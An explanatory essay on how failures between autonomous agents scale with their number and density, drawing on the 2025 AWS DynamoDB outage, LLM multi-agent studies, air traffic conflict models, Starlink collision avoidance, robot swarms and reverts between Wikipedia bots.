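# How failures between autonomous agents change as more of them share an environment

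## What density means and how failures between agents are counted

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that senses an environment and acts on it without a person approving each action. Examples include trading programs, bots that tidy Wikipedia, warehouse robots and coding assistants that run on a large language model (LLM). When several agents share a market, page, corridor or codebase, they can block or outbid one another or undo one another's work, even if each behaves as its designers intended. Companies are deploying more LLM agents, so it matters how such failures grow with the number of agents.

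Two agents are enough to cause a large failure. On the night of October 19, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to its DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region, and disruption to other services lasted until the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two copies of the same program.

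The program maintains DNS records, which translate a service's name into the numeric addresses of its machines. A component called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan for where traffic should go, and a DNS Enactor applies it. AWS ran three independent Enactors for resilience. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place.

That night one Enactor hit unusual delays. While it worked slowly through its list of addresses, the Planner kept issuing newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began a clean-up that deletes very old plans. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's regional address. Its check was long out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now live, and this removed every IP address for the service. No Enactor could apply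 a later plan to what remained, and engineers had to make the repair by hand.

Engineers restored the records by 2:25 AM, but the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes, and many leases had lapsed. When DynamoDB came back, the program managing the leases tried to renew them all, but there were so many servers that leases timed out before the work finished, which added more work to the queue. The engineers throttled incoming requests and restarted machines, and EC2 didn't return to normal until 1:50 PM.

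Numbers mattered differently in each half of this incident. The deletion required two Enactors, and more would not have made it worse. Running only one would have prevented it but left AWS without a spare. The lease backlog was a direct result of how many servers needed renewal at once. Adding agents might therefore make a collision between two of them more likely, make the consequences of a collision larger, or do neither.

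### Agents and what they share

The Enactors follow fixed rules, so some definitions would not count them as agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, reserves the term "AI agent" for systems that decide adaptively instead of following a set plan. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also counts rule-based automation, along with chess engines and self-driving cars. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes even the controller of a heating system. The broad definition suits a question about the number of agents, because the longest records come from programs with fixed rules, and a smarter Enactor with the same out-of-date check could have made the same mistake.

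A shared environment is anything that several agents can change or use up. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coordination among LLM agents, divides actions into reads, which leave the environment unchanged, and writes, which change it. Suppose one coding agent reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls one of them, while another agent renames that function. Each completes its own task correctly, but the program no longer runs. Yang and colleagues call this a stale read. In a lost update, two agents edit different parts of the same version of a file, and whichever saves last overwrites the other's work. The Amazon outage combined a stale check with an overwrite. LLM agents are especially exposed to this because they reason for seconds or minutes before acting in milliseconds, and while they reason, the information they rely on can go out of date,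 as it did for the slow Enactor.

An interaction failure is a harmful or wasteful outcome that arises from what agents do to one another and that no agent would have produced alone. This definition is easy to apply to the Enactors but harder elsewhere. Reid and colleagues, in the 2025 report, imagine a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", after which a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units. Because the misreading involved only one agent but the order depended on both, one analyst might count the whole episode as an interaction failure and another might count none of it. Two studies of the same system could report different totals for that reason alone.

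### Density, pairs and encounters

Ten agents can each meet nine others, which makes 45 pairs once each pair is counted only once. In general, n agents can form n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Ten times as many agents form roughly a hundred times as many pairs, which is probably why people often expect failures to grow with the square of the number of agents.

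The formula assumes that all the agents share one thing. If 100 agents work on a single file, all 4,950 pairs could interfere, but if each agent has its own file, none can. With ten agents to a file, 450 pairs could interfere. If each agent picks one of 100 files at random, about 50 pairs, on average, will share a file. These cases all have 100 agents but differ in density, which is the number of active agents relative to the size or capacity of what they share.

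Density also determines how fast the count grows. If there are always ten agents to a file, the number of pairs sharing a file grows in proportion to the number of agents, from 450 pairs with 100 agents to 4,500 with 1,000. If the environment stays the same size, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, and the agents also have less room to avoid conflicts. *Tensor-Coord* (2026), a study of language models that plan robot routes, defines density as the number of robots divided by the number of cells in a grid. In that study, five robots on a six-by-six grid already had few alternative routes.

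The space relevant to density can be much smaller than the whole system. Reid and colleagues report, based on interviews with companies in mid-2026, that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately, but that agents working for different employees may use the same documents, calendars and codebases. A company with thousands of agents could have very low density on most of its files and high density on one popular spreadsheet.

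A possible pair of agents produces a failure only if both use the same thing within the same stretch of time and the encounter then goes badly. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) counted both encounters and failures in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* They placed two to six simulated robots on a 20-by-20 grid with as many goals as robots. Each robot had its own copy of a language model, which ranked the goals. If several robots chose the same goal, each copy separately named the robot that should have it. Across seven models and 3,500 trials there were 8,511 conflicts, about 2.4 per trial, and 82% of them involved just two robots. Only nine trials failed, meaning that the robots had not all arrived within 100 steps. When a fixed rule gave every contested goal to the lowest-numbered robot instead, 37 trials failed.

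The number of robots was the same under both methods, so the fourfold difference came from how the methods settled conflicts. The number of conflicts also varied by model. On identical maps, Qwen2.5-VL generated 1,497 conflicts and the two Gemma 4 models generated between 653 and 668 each, because the models ranked the goals differently. These were tiny groups with full information and a common aim, so the result is weak evidence about hundreds of agents working for rival owners. It does show that a count of conflicts can't be treated as a count of failures.

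Even counting conflicts can be hard. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how LLM agents manage computing workloads, searched the transcripts of 390 trials for signs of competition over resources. It found messages about full disks in 56 trials, file locks in 29 and clashing network ports in 12. But there were two to four times as many matches as affected trials, which suggested that the same message was appearing repeatedly within a transcript. The researchers published a list of cases and declined to calculate a rate.

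### Four ways of counting

Even with a reliable count of failures, how the failure rate changes depends on what the count is divided by. Suppose a company has 10 coding agents sharing a codebase, and a year later it has 100, each doing less work than before.

| In one month | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Total failures | 20 | 120 |
| Failures per agent | 2.0 | 1.2 |
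| Failures per 100 edits | 2 | 3 |
| Hours of repair | 20 | about 360 |

Total failures rose sixfold while failures per agent fell by 40%, and a manager could fairly report either figure. Failures per action rose, so each edit became riskier even as failures per agent fell. The last row shows severity, measured by repair time. In the early month, every failure took an hour to repair. In the later month, 119 failures took half an hour each and one took 300 hours, so the typical repair time halved while the total grew eighteenfold.

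Severity needs its own column because we can learn little about rare large failures from a record of many small ones. The Enactors' race would add only one to any tally of interaction failures at AWS, however severe it was. Risk managers therefore treat likelihood and consequence separately, as do both Gradient Institute reports and Darius and colleagues.

Real experiments show the same divergence between measures. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a study of cooperation among LLM agents, doubling a group running on OpenAI's o3-mini from 10 to 20 agents raised completed tasks from 102.8 to 187.0. Output per agent fell only slightly, from 10.3 to 9.4. Judged by completed tasks alone, the system scaled quite well, but the study's measure of pipeline efficiency fell from 95.4% to 46.8%.

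### The scaling exponent

Researchers often compress a relationship like this into one number. They suppose that failures F grow with the number of agents n as

F = c × n^b

where c is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. If b is 1, doubling the agents doubles the failures. If b is 2, doubling the agents quadruples them. The per-agent failure rate grows as n^(b−1), so it rises when b is above 1, stays flat at 1 and falls below 1. The exponent also gives the cost of one more agent, which is about b times the current average per agent.

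To read b from data, one plots the logarithm of F against the logarithm of n and takes the slope of the line. With only two observations,

b = log(F₂/F₁) / log(n₂/n₁)

For the invented company, this gives an exponent of log 6 / log 10, or about 0.8, for the number of failures and about 1.3 for repair hours. Both are correct, so anyone quoting an exponent has to say which quantity it describes.

The exponent also depends on whether the environment grows with the number of agents. If every pair of agents has the same small chance of a failure, the exponent is close to 2 in a fixed environment and 1 in an environment that grows in step with the agents. Small counts also make the exponent unreliable. If failures rise from 2 to 8 as the number of agents doubles, the exponent is 2, but if chance had produced 4 failures in the earlier period, it would be 1.

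Some systems have no meaningful exponent. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for LLM agents that share access to a model provider, and tests it on a simulated server that limits how many requests it accepts. With five agents there was no contention and everything worked. With ten or more and no coordination, between 72% and 100% of agents failed; the scheduler cut that to between 0% and 18%. Failures began at a threshold, but a line fitted to those points would suggest that they grew steadily. An extra agent causes no failures below the threshold but can make most of the others fail just above it. The capacity ratio, which is the amount of a resource divided by the number of agents trying to use it, describes such a case better.

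### What changes along with the numbers

An experimenter can add agents while holding everything else constant, but this rarely happens outside experiments. When a market or website gains agents over ten years, the agents also tend to become faster, busier, more alike, and less closely supervised by humans.

Activity is the easiest of these to mistake for an effect of numbers. Suppose the agents double, each becomes twice as active, and failures quadruple. Plotted against the number of agents, failures grow with an exponent of 2, even though the number of actions also quadrupled and the risk per action stayed the same. Faster agents also leave people less time to step in, so a failure that someone would once have stopped can run its course. Reid and colleagues list the point at which agents outpace human reviewers as a separate risk factor. Weaker supervision can also lead to undercounting,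 because people don't log failures they don't see.

Similarity between agents affects how their failures cluster more than how many occur on average. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, about one fails each day. If they are copies with the same flaw, triggered by the same conditions, all 100 fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is one failure a day in both cases. For a fleet of agents on one model, the central question in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is whether their failures move together and whether the total can exceed what an institution can bear even though each agent looks acceptable by itself. Using different models does not fully remove the problem. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in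 which, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Even controlled tests have trouble separating these factors. *CodeCRDT* (2025), a study of coding agents that work in parallel, ran 600 trials but did not isolate the effect of parallel work from other influences, including the amount of code the agents wrote, the model's varying response time, and the overhead of watching other agents' changes. That overhead grows with the number of agents multiplied by the number of changes.

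Operators also fix the faults that cause failures. After the October outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning them back on. If a later year had more Enactors and no such outage, that fix would be part of the reason.

### Claims that more agents mean more instability

Several recent papers assert this relationship. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, writes that as agent populations grow, the complexity of a system's dynamics "may increase exponentially", leading to instability. The only support is a citation to a 2024 paper by Ma and colleagues on controlling large networks. Peking University (2024), where the research group is based, describes that paper as presenting a method that makes learning and decision-making in multi-agent systems scale markedly better. The method makes progress on the difficulty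 Campedelli has in mind, but it doesn't measure instability.

In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues also state, without giving data, that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when agents work together. The claim is fair as arithmetic, since ten agents with two options each have 1,024 joint outcomes and twenty have more than a million. But it does not cover what share of those outcomes is harmful or how often agents reach them.

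Yang and colleagues give more evidence for their claim that "adding agents often reduces reliability". They cite failure rates between 41% and 86.7% for multi-agent systems on popular benchmarks, along with results from systems tested with and without safeguards against conflicting edits. The failure rates show that these systems often fail, but not that they fail more as they get bigger. The tests of safeguards are more informative. In one, a coding system called CAID scored 63.3% when each agent worked in an isolated copy of the code and the system checked the changes before merging them, and 55.5% without that isolation. A single agent scored 57.2%. Using several agents instead of one therefore raised the score when they worked in separate copies and lowered it when they all worked in the same files.

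## Chance encounters between aircraft, satellites and robots

Two aircraft with unrelated destinations can come too close just because they cross the same airspace at the same time. This is the simplest way for agents to interfere with one another, because it requires no connection between their goals. Air traffic researchers estimate the rate of such encounters with a physics model that predicts how often gas molecules collide.

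In air traffic, a conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will breach the minimum separation within a set time, such as the next five minutes, unless someone acts. An intrusion is an actual breach.

### The encounter model

Suppose that N aircraft fly at one altitude over an area A and must stay a distance S apart. Pick two of them and treat the second as standing still, so that the first approaches at their relative speed v. Over a time t, the first aircraft travels a distance vt. Anything within S on either side of its path is too close, so it sweeps out a strip 2S wide and vt long. If the second aircraft is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it lies in the strip is

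p = 2Svt / A

Multiplying this by the number of pairs gives the expected number of conflicts at any moment:

C = N(N−1)/2 × 2Svt / A

In a fixed area, the number of conflicts grows almost exactly with the square of the number of aircraft, and in proportion to their relative speed and the width of the protected zone around each one. When aircraft fly at different altitudes, each protected zone sweeps out a volume instead of a strip, so doubling both the horizontal and the vertical separation quadruples the conflicts.

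The relative speed of two aircraft depends on their headings. If both fly at 400 knots, it is zero when they fly in the same direction and 800 knots when they fly head-on. If headings are random, it averages 4/π times the speed of each aircraft, or about 509 knots.

In a circular region 300 nautical miles across, with a required separation of 5 nautical miles and a look-ahead time of five minutes, the strip is 10 nautical miles wide and about 42 long, or 0.6% of the region. With 100 aircraft there are 4,950 pairs and about 30 conflicts. With 200 there are 19,900 pairs and about 119 conflicts, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the total and raises the average per aircraft from 0.6 to 1.2. If the region's area doubles along with the traffic, there are about 60 conflicts and the average per aircraft stays at 0.6.

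### Tests in simulated air traffic

In *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs* (2018), Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues tested a version of this model that includes climbing and descending aircraft. They simulated almost three million flights at ten densities, from 5 to 100 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. The aircraft took no avoiding action, so the conflict counts reflected only the traffic and the design of the airspace.

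When aircraft could choose any direct route and altitude, a curve of the form C = aN², where C is the number of conflicts and N the number of aircraft, fitted the counts closely, and the model's predictions needed a correction of only 0.3%. With the study's settings, the formula gives about 2 conflicts at any moment for the 58 aircraft at the lowest density and about 830 for the 1,117 at the highest, or about 370 times as many conflicts for 19 times as many aircraft.

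This is stronger evidence for the arithmetic than for how real traffic behaves. The simulated aircraft had evenly spread positions and headings, as the model assumes, and the researchers chose those headings because they produce the most conflicts. They also fixed the curve's exponent at two instead of estimating it from the data. On free routes, giving the aircraft different speeds barely changed the number of conflicts, so that simplification did little harm there.

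Sunil and colleagues then sorted cruising aircraft into eight flight levels. Fixed levels alone, with every heading allowed on each, cut total conflicts by 35.5% at the highest density. Restricting the headings on each level reduced conflicts between cruising aircraft further:

| Range of headings on each level | Predicted reduction | Simulated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| 90° | 60.1% | 63.3% |
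| 45° | 79.6% | 79.2% |

Sorting aircraft into flight levels by heading reduces conflicts because it lowers their relative speed. When each level covers a 45° range of headings, aircraft on the same level fly in roughly the same direction, so their average relative speed drops from 509 knots to 104. Sorting cut conflicts by 79%, but they still grew with the square of the number of aircraft, so cruising traffic would only have to grow about 2.2 times to cancel the reduction.

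The rule also didn't apply to climbing or descending aircraft, and conflicts involving them didn't fall at all. With the 45° range, these made up 77.8% of the remaining conflicts.

Some kinds of structure increase conflicts. In *A Simulation Framework for Fast Design Space Exploration* (2019), which simulated small drones, routes that followed a street grid led to longer flights and a higher conflict ratio than direct routes. A grid concentrates drones on the same few lines and makes them cross at the same corners. *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (2026) derives upper limits on conflicts where streams of traffic merge and cross. In that analysis, an intermediate amount of structure works better than very constrained or very dispersed traffic.

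### When avoiding one conflict causes another

Real aircraft do take avoiding action, and a detour makes a flight longer, which gives it more chances to meet other traffic. Suppose an aircraft meets c conflicts per mile, its planned route is D miles long, and each avoidance manoeuvre adds d miles. The total number of conflicts on the flight, K, is then

K = c(D + dK), so K = cD / (1 − cd)

Without avoidance, the total would be cD. Each detour brings cd new conflicts. As traffic gets denser, c rises, and when cd reaches 1, each manoeuvre leads on average to another, without end.

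Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2018), in *CAMDA*, measured this effect by running identical traffic with and without avoidance. They used the Domino Effect Parameter (DEP), which is the number of conflicts with avoidance divided by the number without it, minus 1. It gives the number of extra conflicts per original conflict. In their model it depends on the density ρ as follows:

DEP = ρ / (ρ_max − ρ)

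Here ρ_max is the density at which the chain of manoeuvres never ends. At a tenth of that limit, there is about one extra conflict for every nine original ones. At half the limit there is one extra conflict for each original, and at 90% there are nine. Total conflicts therefore have no fixed scaling exponent. The formula implies a local exponent of 2 plus the DEP, so the exponent is close to 2 in light traffic, 3 at half the limit and 11 at 90%.

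The simulations covered 8 to 80 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, compared with a peak of 32 in the upper airspace over the Netherlands in 2017. The results followed the predicted curve, although they were noisy at low densities. But the researchers had to estimate the extra distance per conflict from the same simulations, and they found ρ_max by extending the fitted curve. Their model also assumes that avoidance doesn't change the number of conflicts per mile. That held up to a density of about 40, but above it aircraft met more conflicts per mile when avoidance was on.

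The limit fell to a third when aircraft avoided one another by climbing or descending instead of turning or changing speed. Traffic is packed more tightly vertically, so a change of altitude is more likely to put an aircraft in the path of another, even though the required vertical gap was only a thirtieth of the horizontal one.

An earlier study shows that a simulation can easily hide knock-on conflicts. In *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017) tried to predict the limit for aircraft at a single altitude without fitting it to the results. The prediction was accurate with a separation of 2.5 nautical miles, but with 5 nautical miles it was almost 53% below the fitted estimate. In the denser traffic, avoidance manoeuvres were pushing aircraft out of the simulated area. The program deleted these aircraft, so they could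 cause no more conflicts and the airspace looked more stable than it was.

Agents can also avoid one another by waiting. The drones in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023) form queues, and when two drones meet head-on, small errors in their measured positions help them choose which side to pass on. The designers analysed flight logs from 97 drones in dense traffic and concluded that, above a certain limit, throughput could grow only if landing places were also stacked vertically, for example on every floor of a tall building.

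### Collision avoidance in orbit

SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites provide a record from outside the simulator. They use an automated system to avoid collisions, and every six months SpaceX reports their manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission. The reported totals were 144,404 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025 (de Selding, *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*), 148,696 in the next six months (de Selding, *SpaceX*) and 207,152 in the six months to May 2026 (SpaceX, 2026).

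Tesla North's *Space Is Getting Crowded* (2026) puts the number of active Starlink satellites in January 2026 at roughly 9,400. Dividing the manoeuvres made in the second half of 2025 by that number gives a yearly rate of about 32 per satellite. For the following six months, SpaceX reported yearly rates of about 36 per first-generation satellite and 46 per second-generation satellite. Those rates imply a fleet of about 9,800 and an average across both generations of 42 manoeuvres per satellite per year, or about one every nine days.

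Manoeuvres thus rose by 39% while the fleet grew by perhaps 4%, which would imply a scaling exponent of about 8. Even if the earlier fleet had only 9,000 satellites, the exponent would be about 4, far more than chance encounters within a growing fleet could explain.

One possible reason is a lower risk threshold for manoeuvring, which produces more manoeuvres even if nothing in orbit has changed. De Selding reported that SpaceX lowered its threshold in the period to May 2025, which made that total hard to compare with earlier ones. In its July 2026 report, SpaceX described its current threshold as "even more conservative". Its satellites now move if the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also applies criteria based on how closely two objects will pass.

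It also means that few of these manoeuvres were narrow escapes. If all 207,152 had responded to a risk exactly at the threshold, ignoring those risks would have caused an average of 0.06 collisions. Some of the risks were no doubt much higher, so the true figure is probably larger, but the number of manoeuvres is little help in estimating it.

The encounters aren't evenly distributed either. SpaceX listed the ten objects its satellites dodged most often, all of which belonged to other operators. Together they prompted 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5% of the total, although Tesla North's figures imply about 5,000 working satellites outside Starlink. The model of randomly moving molecules doesn't fit this well. If Starlink satellites mostly dodge other operators' objects, the relevant number of pairs is the size of the fleet multiplied by the number of those objects, so doubling only the fleet would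 double the manoeuvres instead of quadrupling them.

SpaceX also recorded 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, the prediction of the other object's path was poor or came too late. Five of the 19 involved newly launched satellites that nobody had yet tracked properly, and another five involved a single old spacecraft that has long booms and is hard to track by radar. The other three events happened because an outage at a data-sharing website delayed warnings. Better tracking could therefore prevent most of these events without reducing the number of satellites.

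### Robot teams that get in their own way

Robots sharing a floor can also collide or block one another, but adding robots often helps at first because a team may need several to do its job well. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes an early simulation of up to five robots collecting objects, in which adding one to three robots to a single robot improved performance.

In *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of physical interference between robots. Each simulated robot sampled the tiles near it, and the majority decided whether the floor had more black or white tiles. As teams grew, accuracy rose and then levelled off if the robots couldn't obstruct one another, but rose and then fell if they could. This rise and fall is also familiar from computers that compete for shared resources.

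Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, found the team size at which performance peaked in three other simulations, each in a space of fixed size. In one, robots nudged scattered pucks towards a goal. Over 1,000 runs of each team size from 1 to 20, teams of about six robots did best. In another, robots moved as a group towards a light, but each could sense only whether something blocked its view of the light. Speed peaked at around 15 robots. Larger groups could get stuck because the robots kept swerving to avoid one another.

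With ten or more robots pushing pucks, a run tended either to succeed or to end in a jam, with little in between, so the average did not describe a typical run. The third simulation modelled a warehouse where robots hang from rails and carry goods to a packing station. Output rose in step with arrivals up to about 10,000 robots an hour, when a few of the 96 runs collapsed into congestion. As arrivals increased further, more runs collapsed until all of them did.

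An operator who picks the team size with the best average output may therefore have a team that is close to breaking down. Kuckling and colleagues add that a team can work well for a long time before it jams, so a short trial might miss the danger. In one version of their mathematical model, the same number of robots can settle into either a working state or a jammed one. If real teams behave this way, removing a few robots after a jam might not clear it.

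Changing the layout can help more than changing the number of robots. In *A Scalable and Adaptable Multiple-Place Foraging Algorithm for Ant-Inspired Robot Swarms* (2016), simulated robots brought objects either to one central collection point or to the nearest of several. With 64 robots, using four collection points instead of one raised the number of objects collected per robot by up to 66%. Even with four points, each robot collected fewer objects on average as the swarm grew.

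## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia bots can interfere with one another months apart, because an edit stays on the page until somebody changes it, whereas aircraft and robots get in each other's way only when they are in the same place at the same time.

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits the encyclopedia from its own account, usually to do repetitive work such as repairing links or removing vandalism. Bots usually make up less than 0.1% of an edition's users, but in 2014 they made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions. A revert restores an earlier version of a page, which cancels all the changes made since that version. Researchers use reverts to measure conflict because a computer can find them in any language. The computer calculates a short code, or hash, from each version's full text, and two versions with the same hash are identical.

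Two bots can keep reverting each other even if both work exactly as their developers intended. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes one such case. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematics articles and wrote its links in a long form that gave the article's title twice, once as the destination and once as the text to display. FrescoBot removed the repetition from such links, which didn't change what readers saw. Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update, and FrescoBot shortened it again a month or two later. No version of the page could satisfy both rules, so the exchange ran from April 2010 to October 2012, through 41 reverts, until someone raised it on a discussion page and a developer fixed it.

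Mathbot could respond within a day, but each round of reverts had to wait for FrescoBot, which was slower. A third bot that followed FrescoBot's rule but ran daily would have produced far more reverts from the same disagreement. Researchers have since created this kind of clash on purpose by giving language-model agents contradictory tasks on one server.

### The first count, from 2001 to 2010

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, collected every edit from roughly the first ten years of 13 Wikipedia language editions and identified 1,549 bots. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human reverted other humans 3 times on average. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese.

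These figures count failures per agent, if reverts are failures at all, and bots make far more edits than people do. The comparison reverses per edit, with reverts making up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits. The gap between the German and Portuguese editions also disappeared once the researchers accounted for the greater activity of Portuguese bots.

Reverts between bots kept rising after about 2008, even though the number of bots and the volume of their edits grew more slowly. The share of pairs in which each bot had reverted the other stayed level or rose slightly, and Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bot owners had not learned to spot conflicts any faster.

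A less troubling explanation for the rise is that bots have more bot edits to undo each year, because those edits pile up even if the number of bots stays the same. The delays that Geiger and Halfaker measured fit this explanation. On English Wikipedia, half of the bot edits that other bots reverted in 2008 had stood for more than 26 days. By 2016 that median had reached 299 days, partly because bots were by then clearing out old links.

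Tsvetkova and colleagues also compared Wikipedia editions of different sizes. They took pairs of editors that had exchanged more than five reverts and sorted them by how fast the reverts came and how evenly they were split. In smaller editions, more of the bot pairs reverted each other about equally often. The researchers suggested that bots' greater activity in small editions might explain this, but they also took it as a sign that conflict is more likely where there are fewer bots.

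The evidence doesn't support that reading, because bots can make a larger share of the edits in an edition that has fewer of them. Earlier research cited in the study found that bots make more than half of all edits in small and endangered languages, and sometimes nearly all of them. If bots make 80% of the edits to a page and edits arrive in random order, both edits in a consecutive pair will be by bots 64% of the time. If bots make 15% of the edits, the figure is about 2%. A bot in a small edition therefore has many more chances to undo another bot's work, even if there are few other bots.

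Balance is also a poor measure of conflict. It describes how a pair's reverts divide between the two bots, so an edition could have mostly balanced pairs and hardly any reverts. Bots in small editions mainly add links, and two bots doing the same job tend to revert each other about equally often without disagreeing about anything.

### What the reverts were doing

Geiger and Halfaker suspected that most of these reverts were routine maintenance. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it. They therefore had a stake in the findings, but they published their data and code. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions up to the end of 2016.

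In English articles, 93.2% of the reverts went unanswered, meaning that the same two bots had no further exchange on that page. Another 5.3% belonged to exchanges of exactly two reverts, and only 1.5% to longer ones. In the first study, Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots returned each other's reverts more often than humans did, but they added up the reverts between two bots across all pages, whereas Geiger and Halfaker looked at one page at a time. If two bots each undo some of the other's old edits on different pages, the first method counts those reverts as returned and the second counts them as unanswered.

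One supposed feud, between Xqbot and DarknessBot, began in July 2008, when an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, replacing the hyphen in the title with a longer dash. The old title became a redirect, a page that sends readers to another title. In February 2009 a second editor put spaces around the dash, so anyone using the original title passed through two redirects. Within five hours, Xqbot changed the original title to redirect straight to the newest one.

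Seven months later, a third editor took the spaces out again, which created another double redirect. DarknessBot fixed it by pointing the original title back to the version without spaces. This restored the exact content the redirect page had before Xqbot's edit, so the standard methods count it as a revert, along with 24 more edits that followed within minutes on the article's other redirects.

The two bots were running the same code, and either could have made both repairs. If one bot had made both, the first study would not have counted a revert, because it excluded self-reverts. The number of counted reverts can therefore rise with the number of bots even when the work stays the same. If k identical bots share the repairs equally, the chance that a different bot makes the second repair is 1 − 1/k, which is zero with one bot, 50% with two and 90% with ten.

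Geiger and Halfaker estimated how common such cases were by sorting the reverts using the short explanations that bots attach to their edits, and checking random samples by hand. Repairs to double redirects and to links between languages made up 95.8% of the total. About 3.5% were known fights, were impossible to classify or had the word "revert" in the explanation. From this group, they kept only reverts where the edit had stood for less than 180 days and the two bots had reverted each other more than once on the page. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5% of the total, as their estimate of real conflict. Since reverts between bots were 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles, real conflict made up roughly one bot edit in 20,000 to 40,000 by this estimate.

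The estimate depends heavily on what the researchers knew to look for. English Wikipedia, which they knew best, supplied all but 10 of the 1,732 reverts that they had identified as conflicts and that passed the final filter. Their method implies a conflict rate of about 0.9% of reverts in English articles and 0.2% elsewhere, but some of that gap may be due to conflicts they didn't recognise in other languages. Any method based on identical versions will also miss some conflicts, because if two bots keep changing one line back and forth while people improve the rest of the article, the full text may never return to an earlier state.

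The two studies also cover different years. Geiger and Halfaker's data include 2013, when bots removed huge numbers of obsolete links that no other bot had reason to restore. That year accounts for 99,694 of the 244,793 reverts in English articles. Even if all of those went unanswered, about 89% of the reverts from the other years did too, so the main finding doesn't depend on 2013.

Some of the real conflicts came from faults or mixed instructions. In July 2016 a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, Cyberbot II deleted them again, and the two made 41 reverts to one article in four days. They made 396 reverts across 15 pages, which would be about an eighth of all the real conflict in the estimate. In 2009 an administrator told Cydebot to move articles about Super Nintendo games into a category with a longer name but forgot to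 change the page that RussBot took its instructions from. RussBot moved them all back until its developer noticed. In both cases, one mistake affecting one pair of bots produced a burst of reverts, so the yearly total is a poor guide to how many separate conflicts there were.

Newcomb and Mangane reached a similar conclusion in a small follow-up, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, which examined four English Wikipedia bots over three weeks in January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. Two of the bots mostly reverted themselves while updating lists. People reverted 429 edits by a third, RonBot, many because it had wrongly labelled footballers as having no listed position. RonBot would have made that mistake with no other bot present, so it was not an interaction failure. Newcomb and Mangane closely read samples of only 10 to 20 edits each, too few to rule out rare conflicts.

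The first study's counts are still valid, and so is its observation that well-meant programs can undo each other's work for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages. But they mistakenly treated those reverts as disagreements, and without that assumption, their claim that bots behave "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans" has little support. Neither study gives yearly counts of real conflicts, so nobody can calculate from them how conflict grew with the number of bots.

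### Approving each task

English Wikipedia has had a Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, in some form since 2004. Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to be harmless and useful, to have approval and to use separate accounts. A developer must apply for each task, answer objections from other editors, and keep responding to complaints once the bot is running. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. The policy usually requires ten seconds between edits, which limits how much damage a faulty bot can do before someone stops it.

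It is hard to tell how many conflicts approval prevents, because there is no comparable Wikipedia without it. The committee already existed during most of the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, and approved bots still clashed. Reviewers consider one proposal at a time, but a clash depends on how two bots' rules interact, and 300 bots form 44,850 pairs, too many for anyone to check in advance.

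Every bot has a known owner, so editors have someone to contact when a conflict starts. In all the real conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already found and resolved the problem. Cyberbot II's developer switched it off soon after complaints arrived, fixed the bug and turned it back on. A dispute over Mathbot took longer to resolve, because its developer wanted its lists to link to redirects and other editors did not. They argued for two months, writing 17,500 words, before agreeing that Mathbot would keep such lists outside the encyclopedia's articles.

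### Moving the language links

The other change removed the reason for many of the edits. Before 2013, each article's text listed links to the same subject in other languages. An article that existed in 50 languages needed 49 links on each of its 50 pages, or 2,450 in total. If an editor renamed the article in one language, bots had to update the other 49 pages, then reverse all those updates if another editor changed the name back.

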